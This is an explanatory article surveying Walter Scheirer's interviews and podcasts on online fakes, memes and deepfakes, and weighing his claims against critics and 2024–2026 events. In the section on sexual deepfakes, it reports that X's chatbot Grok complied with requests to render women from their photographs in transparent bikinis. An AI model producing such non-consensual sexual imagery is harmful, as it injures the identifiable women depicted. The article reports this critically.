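# Walter Scheirer's interviews and podcast appearances on online fakes and AI

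## Who Walter Scheirer is and where he has spoken

Walter J. Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. He works on artificial intelligence and computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video. For years he built software to detect manipulated pictures and recordings, then wrote a history of them, *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, which Stanford University Press published in December 2023. In the interviews, podcasts and broadcasts that followed, he told general audiences that most online fakes are jokes, satire and stories, and that AI-made video had not caused the political disaster many people had predicted. His fullest statements date from December 2023 to March 2025, so they concern the AI systems of those years, not those in use at the end of 2026.

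A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Generative AI refers to systems, including chatbots, that produce text, images, sound or video on request. A meme is an image, video or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, usually as a joke or comment. Misinformation is any false content, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive.

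Scheirer draws these last distinctions a little differently. In ThinkND's *The New AI, Part 7*, a podcast episode from Notre Dame's online learning service, he described disinformation as something an intelligence service might craft for a political objective, and misinformation as a story that people misinterpret and pass around. He added fiction as a third category, and said that most of what people call fake news belongs there. This matters when he talks about quantities, because a researcher who uses only the two usual categories will count as misinformation much of what Scheirer counts as fiction.

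### From hacker zines to media forensics

Scheirer came across online fakery as a schoolboy. According to *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023), an interview in the science magazine Nautilus, his first computer was a Texas Instruments machine that plugged into the family television. In middle school, a friend showed him hacker "textfiles", homemade electronic zines that mixed video game cheat codes and instructions for getting into Unix systems with conspiracy stories about UFOs and the paranormal. He was soon spending time in hacker chat channels. Asked whether he had taken part in any famous exploits, he said he wished he had, and credited the somewhat older hackers in his book.

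Scheirer started university in international relations and came to computing by accident, through a research lab job he took to earn extra money, Beasley writes in *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer*, a profile in Notre Dame's magazine. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Lehigh University and his doctorate, which focused on AI, at the University of Colorado. According to the biography printed with *The Strange History—and Even Stranger Future—of Digital Deception*, his short summary of the book, he also directed research and development at Securics, a young computer vision company, and then was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, with a place in its Center for Brain Science. He joined Notre Dame in 2015.

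Scheirer speaks publicly as an insider in his field. AI and Faith's biographical page, *Walter J. Scheirer*, lists him as a board member of the Computer Vision Foundation and as chair of the IEEE Computer Society's group for researchers in pattern analysis and machine intelligence. He also organized a large gallery of AI art at one of the field's main conferences in 2024. But in *Fake or fiction?* (2024), he told the Institute for Social Concerns, a Notre Dame center where he is a faculty fellow, that he is "an oddball computer scientist" whose work mostly connects to the humanities and social sciences. His second book, *Virtue in Virtual Spaces* (2024), applies Catholic social teaching to technology.

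The technical work behind the history book is media forensics, which provides methods for finding out whether and how someone has manipulated an image, video or recording. Scheirer's lab took part in two such projects, supported by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. He recalled on the ThinkND podcast that for many years the wider public hardly knew the field existed. Law enforcement took an interest, as did people in intelligence and defense, who wanted to know where a piece of media trending online had come from and what it was made of.

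In March 2025, Scheirer said on the same podcast that detection algorithms work but have high error rates, that they still belong in research, and that he would be wary of deploying them at scale. He saw more use for them as one piece of evidence among several. When he helps journalists debunk something, he builds a case from signs that are inconclusive on their own. The detector may indicate that an image is synthetic, the image may contain strange artifacts that no real photograph would have, and its history may lead back to an anonymous account. Notre Dame News, the university's press office, lists two USA Today items from the spring of 2024 in which he assessed suspicious pictures. In the April item, he pointed to the hands and the unnaturally rendered fingers as clear signs that the image was most likely AI-generated.

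### How the detection work led to a history book

Scheirer told Beasley that, while working on these projects, he noticed the computer scientists around him assumed that "fake" meant bad and that "anything manipulated was inherently suspicious". This did not fit what he had seen in decades online.

People who build detectors easily make this assumption. A forensic algorithm estimates whether someone has altered a file, but not why, for what audience, or whether anyone took the result for a true record. Pasting a face into a film scene as a joke can involve the same operation as pasting one into a crime scene to ruin someone. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how people use the images. When Scheirer's team looked at what was circulating, they found that most of it was parody or satire.

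Politics also drew Scheirer to the history of fakes. Around 2015 and 2016, as a US presidential election approached, "fake news" became an everyday phrase, and commentators treated the problem as new. Scheirer, who had been working on it for years, doubted that it was and thought someone should write its history. The Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study approached him about a book in 2019 or 2020. He wrote it there as a fellow in the 2020–21 academic year, alongside scholars and practitioners from politics, technology and the arts whose common theme was the nature of trust. He told Beasley that other computer science departments would probably have advised him to stick to developing new algorithms.

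The pandemic helped Scheirer's research because people he already knew in industry and internet subcultures, especially computer hackers, were at home in lockdown with time to talk. He collected what he called war stories from them. Much of the book's originality comes from this unusually good access to the makers of early online fakes. The method has a bias, though, because people recalling their own pranks thirty years later are more reliable about what they intended than about what strangers believed at the time.

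Scheirer argues that online fakery continues a very old habit of telling stories with whatever medium is available. In an interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he compared the internet to Greek pottery and stained-glass windows, on which artisans in different places reworked familiar characters. Creative software now lets everybody do what only artists could do before. He says most of the resulting fakes come from ordinary people making memes for others who share the joke, which he calls participatory fakery, and that trouble tends to start when outsiders take the joke literally. The popular fear is of a perfect fake, a realistic forgery that fools the world into accepting it as a true record of events. In a University of Notre Dame release about the book, Scheirer called that outcome unlikely. He was more concerned about obviously fake content, because it gets far more traction and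 a funny meme can still carry a dangerous message.

Summaries that present Scheirer as telling people not to worry can easily miss that last point. The same release describes his research with his Notre Dame colleague Tim Weninger on an early warning system for manipulated images, deepfake videos and disinformation. The system targets coordinated campaigns that aim to incite violence or threaten the integrity of elections. This work suggests that Scheirer thinks such campaigns are real, but he claims they are a small part of the fake material online and a poor model for the rest.

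### Press, interviews and podcasts

Two large publications discussed the book's argument in late 2023. The New Yorker covered it on 13 November, before the book was out, under the title "What the Doomsayers Get Wrong about Deep Fakes". In a passage that Notre Dame News reproduces, the magazine says Scheirer understands better than most how the new technology could destroy shared knowledge, "yet he sees no signs" of this happening. The New Yorker later named the book one of the best of the year. The Washington Post article of 6 December had a more guarded headline, "Yes, people lie online. But it may matter less than we fear", and cited the book's proposal that much so-called misinformation is better understood as art.

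The publisher's blurb for Scheirer's *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (2023) refers to the "undeniable real-world consequences" of fake content and to fakes that are nearly indistinguishable from the truth. The Chicago broadcaster WGN used almost the same words to introduce him in December 2023. This publicity could have led people to expect a warning from the book, rather than the reassurance suggested by The New Yorker.

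Most of the interviews came within about two months of publication. IEEE Spectrum and Nautilus published long interviews with him in December 2023, and the local station WSBT TV interviewed him about AI and human creativity. In January he was one of six guests on *Deepfakes v democracy* (2024), an episode of the BBC's The Media Show that discussed, among other subjects, whether deepfakes could derail elections. Two days later, LOG OFF, a weekly podcast in which Ryan Perry asks guests about their lives online, released its episode with him, *Deepfakes, AI, hacking, and memes* (2024). He also talked to Ariel Baska, whose podcast Ride the Omnibus covers social justice through pop culture, for an undated episode named after his book, *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*. In 2024 he was the guest on episode 1014 of The Dissenter, an interview podcast.

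Two other appearances are less certain. On 2 April 2024, Wisconsin Public Radio, which produces the interview show To the Best of Our Knowledge, carried an item whose one-line summary repeats a sentence from the Nautilus article almost word for word. It was probably a radio version of the same conversation, though neither Nautilus nor the university's list mentions the show by name. The second is NPR's *The Conspiracy Files* (2024), an episode of the history podcast Throughline that follows conspiracy theories from UFOs through the 11 September 2001 attacks to COVID-19. Stanford University Press lists the episode as coverage of the book in *Links for A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, and UFO stories are a large part of the hacker lore that Scheirer collected. He likely took part, but this is unconfirmed because NPR's description does not name him.

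| Date | Outlet or program | Format | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | IEEE Spectrum | Magazine interview | Full interview |
| 20 December 2023 | Nautilus | Magazine interview | Full interview |
| 26 December 2023 | WSBT TV | Local television | One-line summary |
| 29 December 2023 | WGN | Broadcast interview | One-line summary |
| 24 January 2024 | The Media Show, BBC | Panel discussion, 28 minutes | Episode description |
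| 26 January 2024 | LOG OFF | Podcast | Episode description |
| 12 February 2024 | Institute for Social Concerns | Article based on an interview | Article with quotations |
| 2 April 2024 | Wisconsin Public Radio | Radio item | One-line summary |
| 12 September 2024 | Throughline, NPR | Podcast, 58 minutes; his part unconfirmed | Episode description |
| 2024 | The Dissenter, no. 1014 | Interview podcast | Episode listing |
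| Undated | Ride the Omnibus, no. 207, with Baska | Podcast | Episode description |
| 6 March 2025 (recorded) | ThinkND | Podcast, 37 minutes | Full transcript |

Scheirer's answers are available at length in three of these: the IEEE Spectrum and Nautilus interviews and the ThinkND transcript. The episode descriptions for The Media Show, LOG OFF and Ride the Omnibus are much weaker evidence because they include nothing he said. The Media Show's description establishes only that he was a guest and that the program discussed deepfakes and elections.

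The ThinkND episode is the latest in the table and covers the widest range of topics. Students from a Notre Dame project on AI asked the questions, which went well beyond the book to regulation, chatbots and what a better internet might look like. The transcript appears to be machine-made. It gives his surname as "Shire" and drops some words, so it conveys his views well but is unreliable for his exact wording.

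## His case that most online fakes are stories and jokes

Scheirer argues that people have long used each new medium to tell stories, so a fake picture online is more likely to be part of a story some group is telling than part of a plot to deceive the public.

### From Greek pottery to Photoshop

In the first chapter of his book, Scheirer pairs a Greek jug from about 400 BCE with a meme. The jug shows an owl armed for war as the goddess Athena, and the meme shows Doge, a self-confident Shiba Inu, as Darth Vader. Athenian workshops made hundreds of thousands of painted vases in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, so ordinary households owned pictures that rearranged well-known myths. The painters relied on stock characters, as meme makers do. A satyr could stand in for Heracles, much as Wojak, a melancholy cartoon figure, stands in for Captain America. Saints were the stock characters in the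 stained-glass windows that Scheirer mentioned to IEEE Spectrum.

According to Scheirer's summary of the book, the inventor of an early camera staged the first fake photograph in the 1840s, and studios later let customers order retouching and other effects from a catalog. Soviet propagandists cut purged rivals out of group portraits and left large gaps, which warned viewers what happened to opponents of the party. Scheirer concludes from the surviving examples that people who altered photographs usually wanted viewers to notice. But historians can only collect fakes that somebody has recognized. Successful forgeries would still be archived as genuine photographs, so the known fakes probably overstate how open the fakers were.

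Fashion and advertising firms used Photoshop to alter pictures from the start. Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that this gave the public a very long time to get used to digitally altered images. He thinks retouched bodies in advertisements raise the same issue as altered political pictures, although the political pictures get more attention.

He also needs a reason to treat stories differently from lies, and in the first chapter he draws on two thinkers. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss held that people live in two timelines at once, a historical one and a "myth cycle" of shared stories that help a community deal with contradictions. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a lie as an attempt to deceive someone for a specific, limited purpose, and bullshit as largely empty talk by someone who does not care what is true. Scheirer reasons that memes are too creative to be lies and typically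 have no such immediate purpose, and that they carry too much information to be bullshit, so he classes them with myths. That classification fits a picture of a dog dressed as Darth Vader, but it depends on the maker's intent. A campaign worker who puts a false claim into a funny picture to win votes next week has a specific purpose, and is lying by Frankfurt's definition.

### McLuhan and the information superhighway

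Scheirer blames much of the alarm about fakes on the 1990s slogan "information superhighway". Companies that wanted to do business online used it to promote the internet as more or less a database of facts for commerce and education. People who expect the internet to be a database see anything invented on it as an error.

Scheirer prefers the vision of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who coined the phrase "the medium is the message". By Scheirer's account, McLuhan predicted in the 1960s that people all over the world would share what they imagined over a network, and he welcomed the prospect because fiction helps people make sense of events. Scheirer told Nautilus that McLuhan, a convert to Catholicism, saw his faith as the ultimate media system because it keeps believers in communion with God, the saints and the dead.

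In his summary of the book, Scheirer goes further and writes that hackers built the internet's infrastructure on McLuhan's ideas. This is hard to reconcile with his own first chapter, which traces Ethernet to Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, the internet's basic protocols to a Defense Department network and the Unix operating system to Bell Labs. McLuhan may have predicted what people would do with the internet, but Xerox, the military and the telephone company that owned Bell Labs paid for much of the early work.

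Scheirer's practical argument does not depend on this history. He told Beasley that huge platforms where everyone talks to everyone will never be a reliable source of facts, and that people should rethink what they expect from the internet instead of regulating social media ever more tightly. This advice is sensible for someone scrolling through jokes, but less useful to people who get their news on the same platforms, where jokes and reports appear in one feed.

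### Satire and the people who miss it

Scheirer's main example of a misread fake is Jonathan Swift's pamphlet "A Modest Proposal" (1729), which attacked the neglect of Ireland's poor by suggesting that they sell their children to the rich as food. Scheirer told Nautilus that public readings still outrage people who think someone is recommending cannibalism. He thinks a lot of what is on the internet is misread in the same way, and that social media feeds make this worse by encouraging people to take what they see at face value.

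Hackers in the 1980s and 1990s wanted new members but were wary of strangers, so they told stories they expected to be misunderstood, which helped them sort the people arriving online. Many newcomers took the stories literally, which the insiders found very funny. Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that the same thing now happens on a far larger scale, including in politics, and that much apparent misinformation is parody or satire that outsiders have not figured out.

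People do make this kind of mistake. *People Are Generating a Flood of Fake News About Trump* (Novak, 2026) describes social media users who take the strange fake images that President Donald Trump posts and make them slightly stranger. The altered versions go viral, and most people never realize that Trump didn't post them. Swift's readers could find the irony by rereading his pamphlet, but a reader can't get this joke without knowing what Trump really posted.

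### The students' search and the lab's image studies

Scheirer gave his interviewers two pieces of evidence that jokes and stories predominate. He sent his students to search the internet for AI-doctored videos, and he told Nautilus that they found "memes all the way down". The magazine's own examples of convincing deepfakes are a fake Tom Cruise talking about hand-washing, Nicolas Cage in every movie ever made, and Joe Biden, Trump and Barack Obama playing a video game together. Neither he nor the magazine said how many students or videos were involved or how the students searched, so this evidence is anecdotal. The exercise also has the same gap as the photographic archive, because the students would mostly find videos that were public and already recognized as doctored.

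The other evidence is his lab's finding that most of the manipulated images in circulation were parody or satire. Two of the lab's papers indicate what kind of material the team was studying.

*Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020) studied Indonesia's presidential election of April 2019. Scheirer is the last of its seven authors. The team collected 174,328 images from Twitter and 1,851,411 from Instagram over the year to 31 May 2019, following hashtags and accounts chosen with help from CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization. Their software looked for images that shared a small detail, such as a hand gesture or a cartoon character, even if the rest differed. It first described many small patches of each image as numbers. It then took a random tenth of the images, searched for the closest matches to each, and grouped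 images connected by chains of matches.

This produced 7,691 clusters. To check that they were coherent, the researchers showed online workers four images from one cluster and one from another, and asked which did not belong. The 1,838 workers whose answers counted were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Students then labeled the clusters by subject. Advertisements made up 21.5% of the images, many of them for a dubious supplement that promised to make adults taller. Nearly 10% showed voters' ink-stained fingers, which people posted to encourage others to vote.

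These pictures are innocuous, but a photograph of an inked finger is not a fake. The students labeled images as advertisement, dyed finger, tweet or text, political, or not related, so the paper contains no count of satire or deception. One more serious cluster contained photographs of voting tally sheets that supporters of the losing candidate, Prabowo Subianto, circulated as evidence of fraud. The team could not tell whether anyone had altered them. At least six people died in the protests after the election, and Theisen and colleagues inferred from the size of the protests that many Indonesians had believed the images. That is plausible, though people may have protested for other reasons.

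The second paper, *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, 2024), draws on 5.3 million posts, containing 3.26 million images, from 989 accounts on the messaging service Telegram. Scheirer is the fifth of six authors. The team described the account holders as Russian "milbloggers", people who post almost exclusively about a conflict. Shortly before the invasion of 24 February 2022, posts rose by 8,925%, or about ninetyfold, and images by 5,352%. The paper gives the period as two weeks in one place and as 15 to 24 February in another, so the exact pace of the rise is unclear.

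The team grouped the 144,048 images from 15 February to 15 March 2022 into 1,988 clusters. Two specialists in the conflict who read Russian and Ukrainian examined a random sample of 362 clusters and judged 33 (9%) to be politically salient, meaning roughly that they concerned events that might influence the course of the war. This split doesn't separate propaganda from jokes. The 33 included a genuine photograph of a Ukrainian minister with satellite internet equipment as well as a fake message that a Ukrainian brigade had surrendered, and the other clusters could contain ordinary war news.

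The researchers also ran two manipulation detectors over the images. They found a higher share of edited pixels per image in the month of the invasion than in the same month of 2021 or 2023. The detectors make errors, as Scheirer has said of such tools in general, and they can flag captions and jokes as well as forged surrender notices. One altered picture showed President Volodymyr Zelensky in front of an American medal he had not received. Theisen and colleagues thought it might be meant to honor him or to mock him as a puppet of the United States. They did not try to determine whether the people posting such images knew they were altered, or whether malice or coordination was involved.

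Both studies show that researchers can find recurring images in collections too large to sort by hand, and the second shows that people posted and edited more images around a crisis. Neither can establish what share of all fakes are jokes. The teams chose sources because they were connected with an election and a war, studied still images rather than video or sound, and did not classify images by intent. An estimate would need a random sample of fakes, including ones sent privately, and judges who knew the communities well enough to tell a joke from a deception. Scheirer's "most" is therefore an informed impression, based on looking at a great many manipulated images, and it may well be right for memes on public platforms.

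### Hackers, QAnon and the 2016 campaign

Some of the fakes in Scheirer's history were meant to fool people and did. Hackers fooled the television program Dateline, which ran a story about a government conspiracy to conceal alien life. They also convinced the Los Angeles Times that they could move satellites in orbit, which was not technically possible. Scheirer puts much of the blame on newsrooms, which he suspects didn't check the satellite story because it was so sensational. One hacker, Chris Goggans, who called himself Erik Bloodaxe, learned that outsiders would pay attention to a made-up story if it was sensational enough and looked plausible to people without technical knowledge.

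IEEE Spectrum asked whether this was an early version of QAnon, the conspiracy movement that grew out of anonymous posts about a secret cabal, and Scheirer replied, "Absolutely." Goggans was promoting a subculture and had no political aims, but Scheirer said the same tactic explains the success of groups like QAnon. They make an extreme claim that seems superficially plausible, and the mainstream media amplify it by covering it. This admission is awkward for his account of satire, because the tactic works only if some outsiders take the story seriously, whereas Swift's point did not depend on anyone believing in the cannibalism.

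Scheirer makes a similar concession about Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In the book he writes that the campaign bombarded the public with "clearly fake visual disinformation". He told IEEE Spectrum that it avoided plausible forgeries and used outrageous meme-style images, which looked like everyone else's parody but carried a more serious political message. He thinks this is why they were so successful.

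If professionals can copy the style of participatory fakery, nobody can identify it by its looks. A researcher who tried would count the campaign's work as jokes. Scheirer acknowledges in his summary that some memes are deceitful and violent. He maintains that much of the violent material is tongue-in-cheek, but leaves open whether it will make people more responsible or "drag us all to hell".

### Insiders who do harm

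In *Internet Imagination Running Amok*, a review of the book for the political site The Bulwark, Dent (2024) disputed the idea that the danger comes from outsiders who miss the joke. The man who killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019 left a manifesto full of in-jokes and misdirection. Dent argued that he understood the culture well and acted for its other members. Dent also mentioned the gunman who went to a Washington pizzeria because of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, the threats against election officials after the 2020 election, and the people who died believing conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

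Scheirer accepts in the book that people occasionally take drastic action because of obviously false information, and gives the plot to kidnap Michigan's governor as an example. He can partly answer Dent by saying that such cases are rare compared with the number of memes, and several of Dent's examples involve false beliefs in general more than fake media. But the New Zealand attack is a serious problem for his account of how harm happens, because the killer understood the jokes and teaching outsiders to recognize satire would not have stopped him.

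### The White House memes of 2026

In January 2026 the White House's official account posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, after her arrest, altered to show her crying. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original. When people objected, a White House communications official wrote that "the memes will continue". Fortune ran the Associated Press report on the dispute as *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026).

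David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the news agency that calling the picture a meme looked like an attempt to cast it as a joke, presumably to protect the White House from criticism. He found its purpose much more ambiguous than that of the administration's earlier cartoonish images. Michael Spikes, a news literacy researcher at Northwestern University, said that people should be able to trust information from the government and that posts like this erode that trust.

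The Republican communications consultant Zach Henry described the audience much as Scheirer does. Henry said that people who are constantly online recognize the picture as a meme at once, while their grandparents may think it is real and ask about it. But Henry considers the confusion helpful, because a fierce reaction makes the post spread.

Scheirer's account of 2016 fits this strategy well, but his defense of satire does not cover the picture. Readers of "A Modest Proposal" can work out from the text that Swift did not mean it, but even a careful viewer of a realistic photograph would have to compare it with the original to learn that the woman in it never cried. By Scheirer's own definitions, the image is closer to a perfect fake than to a meme, though the White House calls it a meme.

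A video that Trump shared with his followers in November 2026 is much closer to what Scheirer described. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* that a user of the social network X made the cartoon, in which martial arts fighters attack reporters at a White House briefing and one of them makes the false claim in the headline. Nobody would mistake it for a recording of a real briefing, but the insult to Obama still comes across.

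### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

Fake sexual images of real people fit neither side of Scheirer's contrast between satire and propaganda. In *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026), from the radio program Science Friday, the journalist Samantha Cole described how users of X had replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the network's chatbot, to put the women in transparent bikinis. Hany Farid, who researches digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that such software finds the person in the picture and replaces everything from the neck down with a generated body. It leaves the face and background alone, so the woman remains identifiable.

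Cole said that victims lose job opportunities, make their accounts private and stop joining conversations, and that they often do not know whether a neighbor or classmate made the image. Much of this harm occurs even if everybody knows the picture is fake and no outsider has misunderstood it. The makers are often ordinary people entertaining one another, so the images fit Scheirer's description of participatory fakery, except that they are not mostly memes, and they are still harmful.

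Scheirer could answer that he has never defended every use of these tools. He told IEEE Spectrum that the key question about online storytelling is whether people do it virtuously, and asked whether the fault lies with the technology or with those who misuse it. But Farid said that many of the requests that worked on Grok failed on ChatGPT and Gemini because those chatbots' developers had chosen to build in safeguards. The amount of abuse therefore depends on companies' design decisions as well as their users' character.

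Fraud and extortion are another difficulty for Scheirer's case. Farid said that a single photograph and ten seconds of someone's voice are now enough to imitate that person, and that listeners cannot distinguish a cloned voice from the real one. A swindler using a cloned voice needs to convince only one person for the length of a phone call. Farid also described extortionists who send fake nude pictures of children to the children themselves, and said that some of the children had taken their own lives. These fakes arrive in private calls and messages, so students searching for doctored videos would not find them. Scheirer could be right that memes far outnumber such cases, but a parent or a bank would learn very little about the danger from that count.

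## Whether deepfakes mislead voters

Much of the alarm about deepfakes was that a realistic video of a candidate would appear shortly before a vote and change the result. In an interview Nautilus published on 20 December 2023, Scheirer said that deepfakes had been online since 2017, and that people had feared from the start that such videos would swing a vote or set off unrest. "But none of that has transpired," he said. A radio version of the same interview, conducted by Anne Strainchamps, includes this sentence, so it doesn't count as a later restatement.

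Scheirer was speaking about the technology's first six years, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 midterms. He also set a demanding standard, since a fake could mislead a great many people without changing who wins, and nobody can rerun an election without the fake to see what difference it made. Interviews about deepfakes often merge the questions of whether fakes are common, whether people believe them, and whether they change votes. His statement addresses only the last question, along with violence.

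The Nautilus article opens with a faked photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly frightened Wall Street in the spring of 2023. The magazine calls it the first major case of a viral AI-generated image moving the market. The hoax was soon exposed, as Scheirer would expect, but prices had already moved.

### Arendt's argument and the Zelensky video

In his summary of the book, Scheirer explains why he expects realistic fakes to fail. He cites Hannah Arendt, the philosopher of totalitarianism, who described truth as "what we cannot change", and he emphasizes the word "we". If many people watched an event, recorded it and told others, a forger has to overcome all of them to change the story later. Scheirer concludes that the perfect fake is "neither prevalent nor effective" as disinformation.

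Scheirer's example is a deepfake from 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to ask his armed forces to stand down. To succeed, the video had to persuade soldiers to leave their trenches. But far too many people in the conflict had connections to Zelensky's government and knew he had said no such thing. The soldiers ignored it and kept fighting.

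Almost everything in this case helped the truth come out. Zelensky could answer for himself, an army has its own channels for passing on orders, and surrender is so drastic that a soldier would want confirmation. A voter would find it much harder to judge a recording of a candidate making an ugly remark at a private dinner. Only the people in the room know whether it is genuine, and the candidate's opponents will expect a denial either way.

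Arendt was thinking of governments that try to rewrite history, which witnesses have years to contradict, but a fake released the night before an election only has to be believed until the polls close. Her essay "Truth and Politics" is also less reassuring than the line Scheirer takes from it, because she thought facts were fragile and warned that people in power could erase them, possibly for good.

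### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

A month after the Nautilus interview, voters in New Hampshire received phone messages in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. After these messages, Scheirer appeared on the BBC's The Media Show with other guests including Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, and Emily Bell, who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The half-hour programme also covered the YouTuber MrBeast and the British government's plans for the BBC.

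The fact-checking organization PolitiFact later reported that a political consultant had hired a street magician from New Orleans to make the audio for the calls. The magician said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Authorities traced the recording to him, and by the end of 2024 the consultant faced a $6 million fine.

The calls are a harder test of Scheirer's argument than the Zelensky video. People received them privately, one at a time, and were asked only to stay at home. Biden's staff knew the message was false, but a correction would have had to reach the same voters before the primary ended. Investigators can find a culprit afterwards, but they can't restore a missed vote. The low price of the recording and the size of the fine don't show how many people stayed home because of the calls.

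PolitiFact regarded the calls as a standout moment partly because nobody repeated them. The lack of imitators supports Scheirer's view that such fakes are rare, but it is weaker support for his view that they don't work, since the publicity and penalties could also have discouraged people from trying.

### Hany Farid on fakes and doubt

In WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?*, broadcast on 15 December 2025, the Berkeley forensics researcher Hany Farid said that people in his perceptual studies can no longer reliably tell real images and voices from fake ones. He expected the same to be true of video within a year. During a video call with a producer before the broadcast, he changed his face to that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was talking.

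In Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Farid also said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to spot them. He has a commercial interest in people taking the problem seriously, because he is a co-founder and the chief science officer of GetReal Labs, which sells detection. But admitting that his own tools can fail is unlikely to help him sell detection. Scheirer also says that detectors have high error rates, so the two largely agree about the technology, though they disagree about its implications.

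Farid said on WBUR that fake videos "don't even have to be that good" when they fit a story that people already want to believe. Fox News at first covered fake videos about food stamp recipients as if they were real. This is a problem for the argument from Arendt. Plenty of people could have contradicted the videos, but a contradiction has to reach an audience that is willing to listen, and the newsroom that might have supplied it was spreading the fakes.

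Farid also argues that once people know anyone can fake a video, a person caught on camera can claim that genuine footage is fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. He said that people were already calling real images and videos from Australia fake that weekend because the story did not suit them. He expects the same in courtrooms, which depend on police body cameras and security footage. He also doubts that a democracy can be stable if its citizens don't share a sense of what is real.

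CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, broadcast in October 2026, opens with a Tomahawk missile strike on an Iranian elementary school that February, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump initially suggested that the missile might have been another country's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American. A government facing such evidence has much to gain if the public will believe that a real video was made with AI.

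Scheirer's argument from Arendt also applies to the liar's dividend. If a crowd saw an event, a politician who calls the footage fake has to overcome the witnesses' accounts. But most voters were not there, and the footage is often their main evidence. The argument therefore holds much better for people close to an event, such as Ukrainian soldiers, than for a distant public.

### Gavin Wilde and the institutional backstop

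Gavin Wilde worked on election security and foreign disinformation at the US National Security Council in 2018 and 2019. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Wilde (2025) accepts Farid's premise that synthetic recordings have become easier to make and harder to tell from real ones. But he looks to institutions rather than digital tools for a better safeguard.

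The philosopher Regina Rini used the word "backstop" in 2018 when she argued that video gives viewers a kind of knowledge that doesn't rely on another person, and that deepfakes threaten it. Someone who doubts that recordings ever worked that way will be less alarmed by deepfakes. Scheirer leans toward that doubt when he quotes the filmmaker Errol Morris, who wrote that photographs are true or false only in relation to statements people make about them. A real photograph of a flooded street becomes misleading when somebody gives it the wrong date. A detector won't flag it, because nobody has altered the image, but an editor who knows where the picture came from can catch the error.

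Wilde, like Scheirer, looks to the past. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he discussed earlier changes in audiovisual technology and the role of fakery in these media over the centuries. The episode also covered what did and did not happen with deepfakes in the 2024 elections, and how law and policy might rely less on technology.

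An institutional backstop depends on institutions that check material and a public that trusts them. A contributor to Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy, agrees that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to people who distrust its issuer, and adds that such institutions are eroding. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the same outlet, describes a case in which checking failed. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, but some legitimate outlets had already published stories from it.

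Those stories were text, so better video detection would not have helped, but a phone call to check that the reporter existed might have. The case therefore supports Wilde's choice of remedy, but it also shows that the remedy requires editors with time to make such calls.

### How common AI fakes were in 2024 and 2026

The 2024 US election was largely consistent with Scheirer's remark of the previous December. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of two major false stories in the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. PolitiFact said in 2026 that people trying to deceive voters in 2024 had still relied largely on older techniques, such as staging pictures or misrepresenting real ones. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation for PolitiFact, told CNS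 Maryland (2026) that AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024.

By 2026 campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. The best running count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its staff identified AI ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own checks for AI visuals, and took spending estimates from the ad-tracking company AdImpact. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the totals for May and September. Rogelberg's Fortune article, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), reports the October update. Deck's Nieman Lab item, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), gives a figure published after the election.

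| Date of count in 2026 | Ads found | Spending on them | Ads with no AI disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | No figure | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% | Rogelberg |
| 12 November (published) | No figure | $187 million | No figure | Deck |

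The Wesleyan group had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the 2024 campaigns. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money in the October count.

These figures show that AI has become ordinary in political advertising, but they are not counts of deepfakes or deceptive ads. An ad counts if AI supplied a shot of two people shaking hands. The missing disclaimers don't separate honest ads from dishonest ones either, because whether an ad has a label can depend on the state as well as on the campaign's honesty. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a legal alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that no federal law regulates these ads and that more than 30 states had passed rules by June 2026, most commonly requiring a label.

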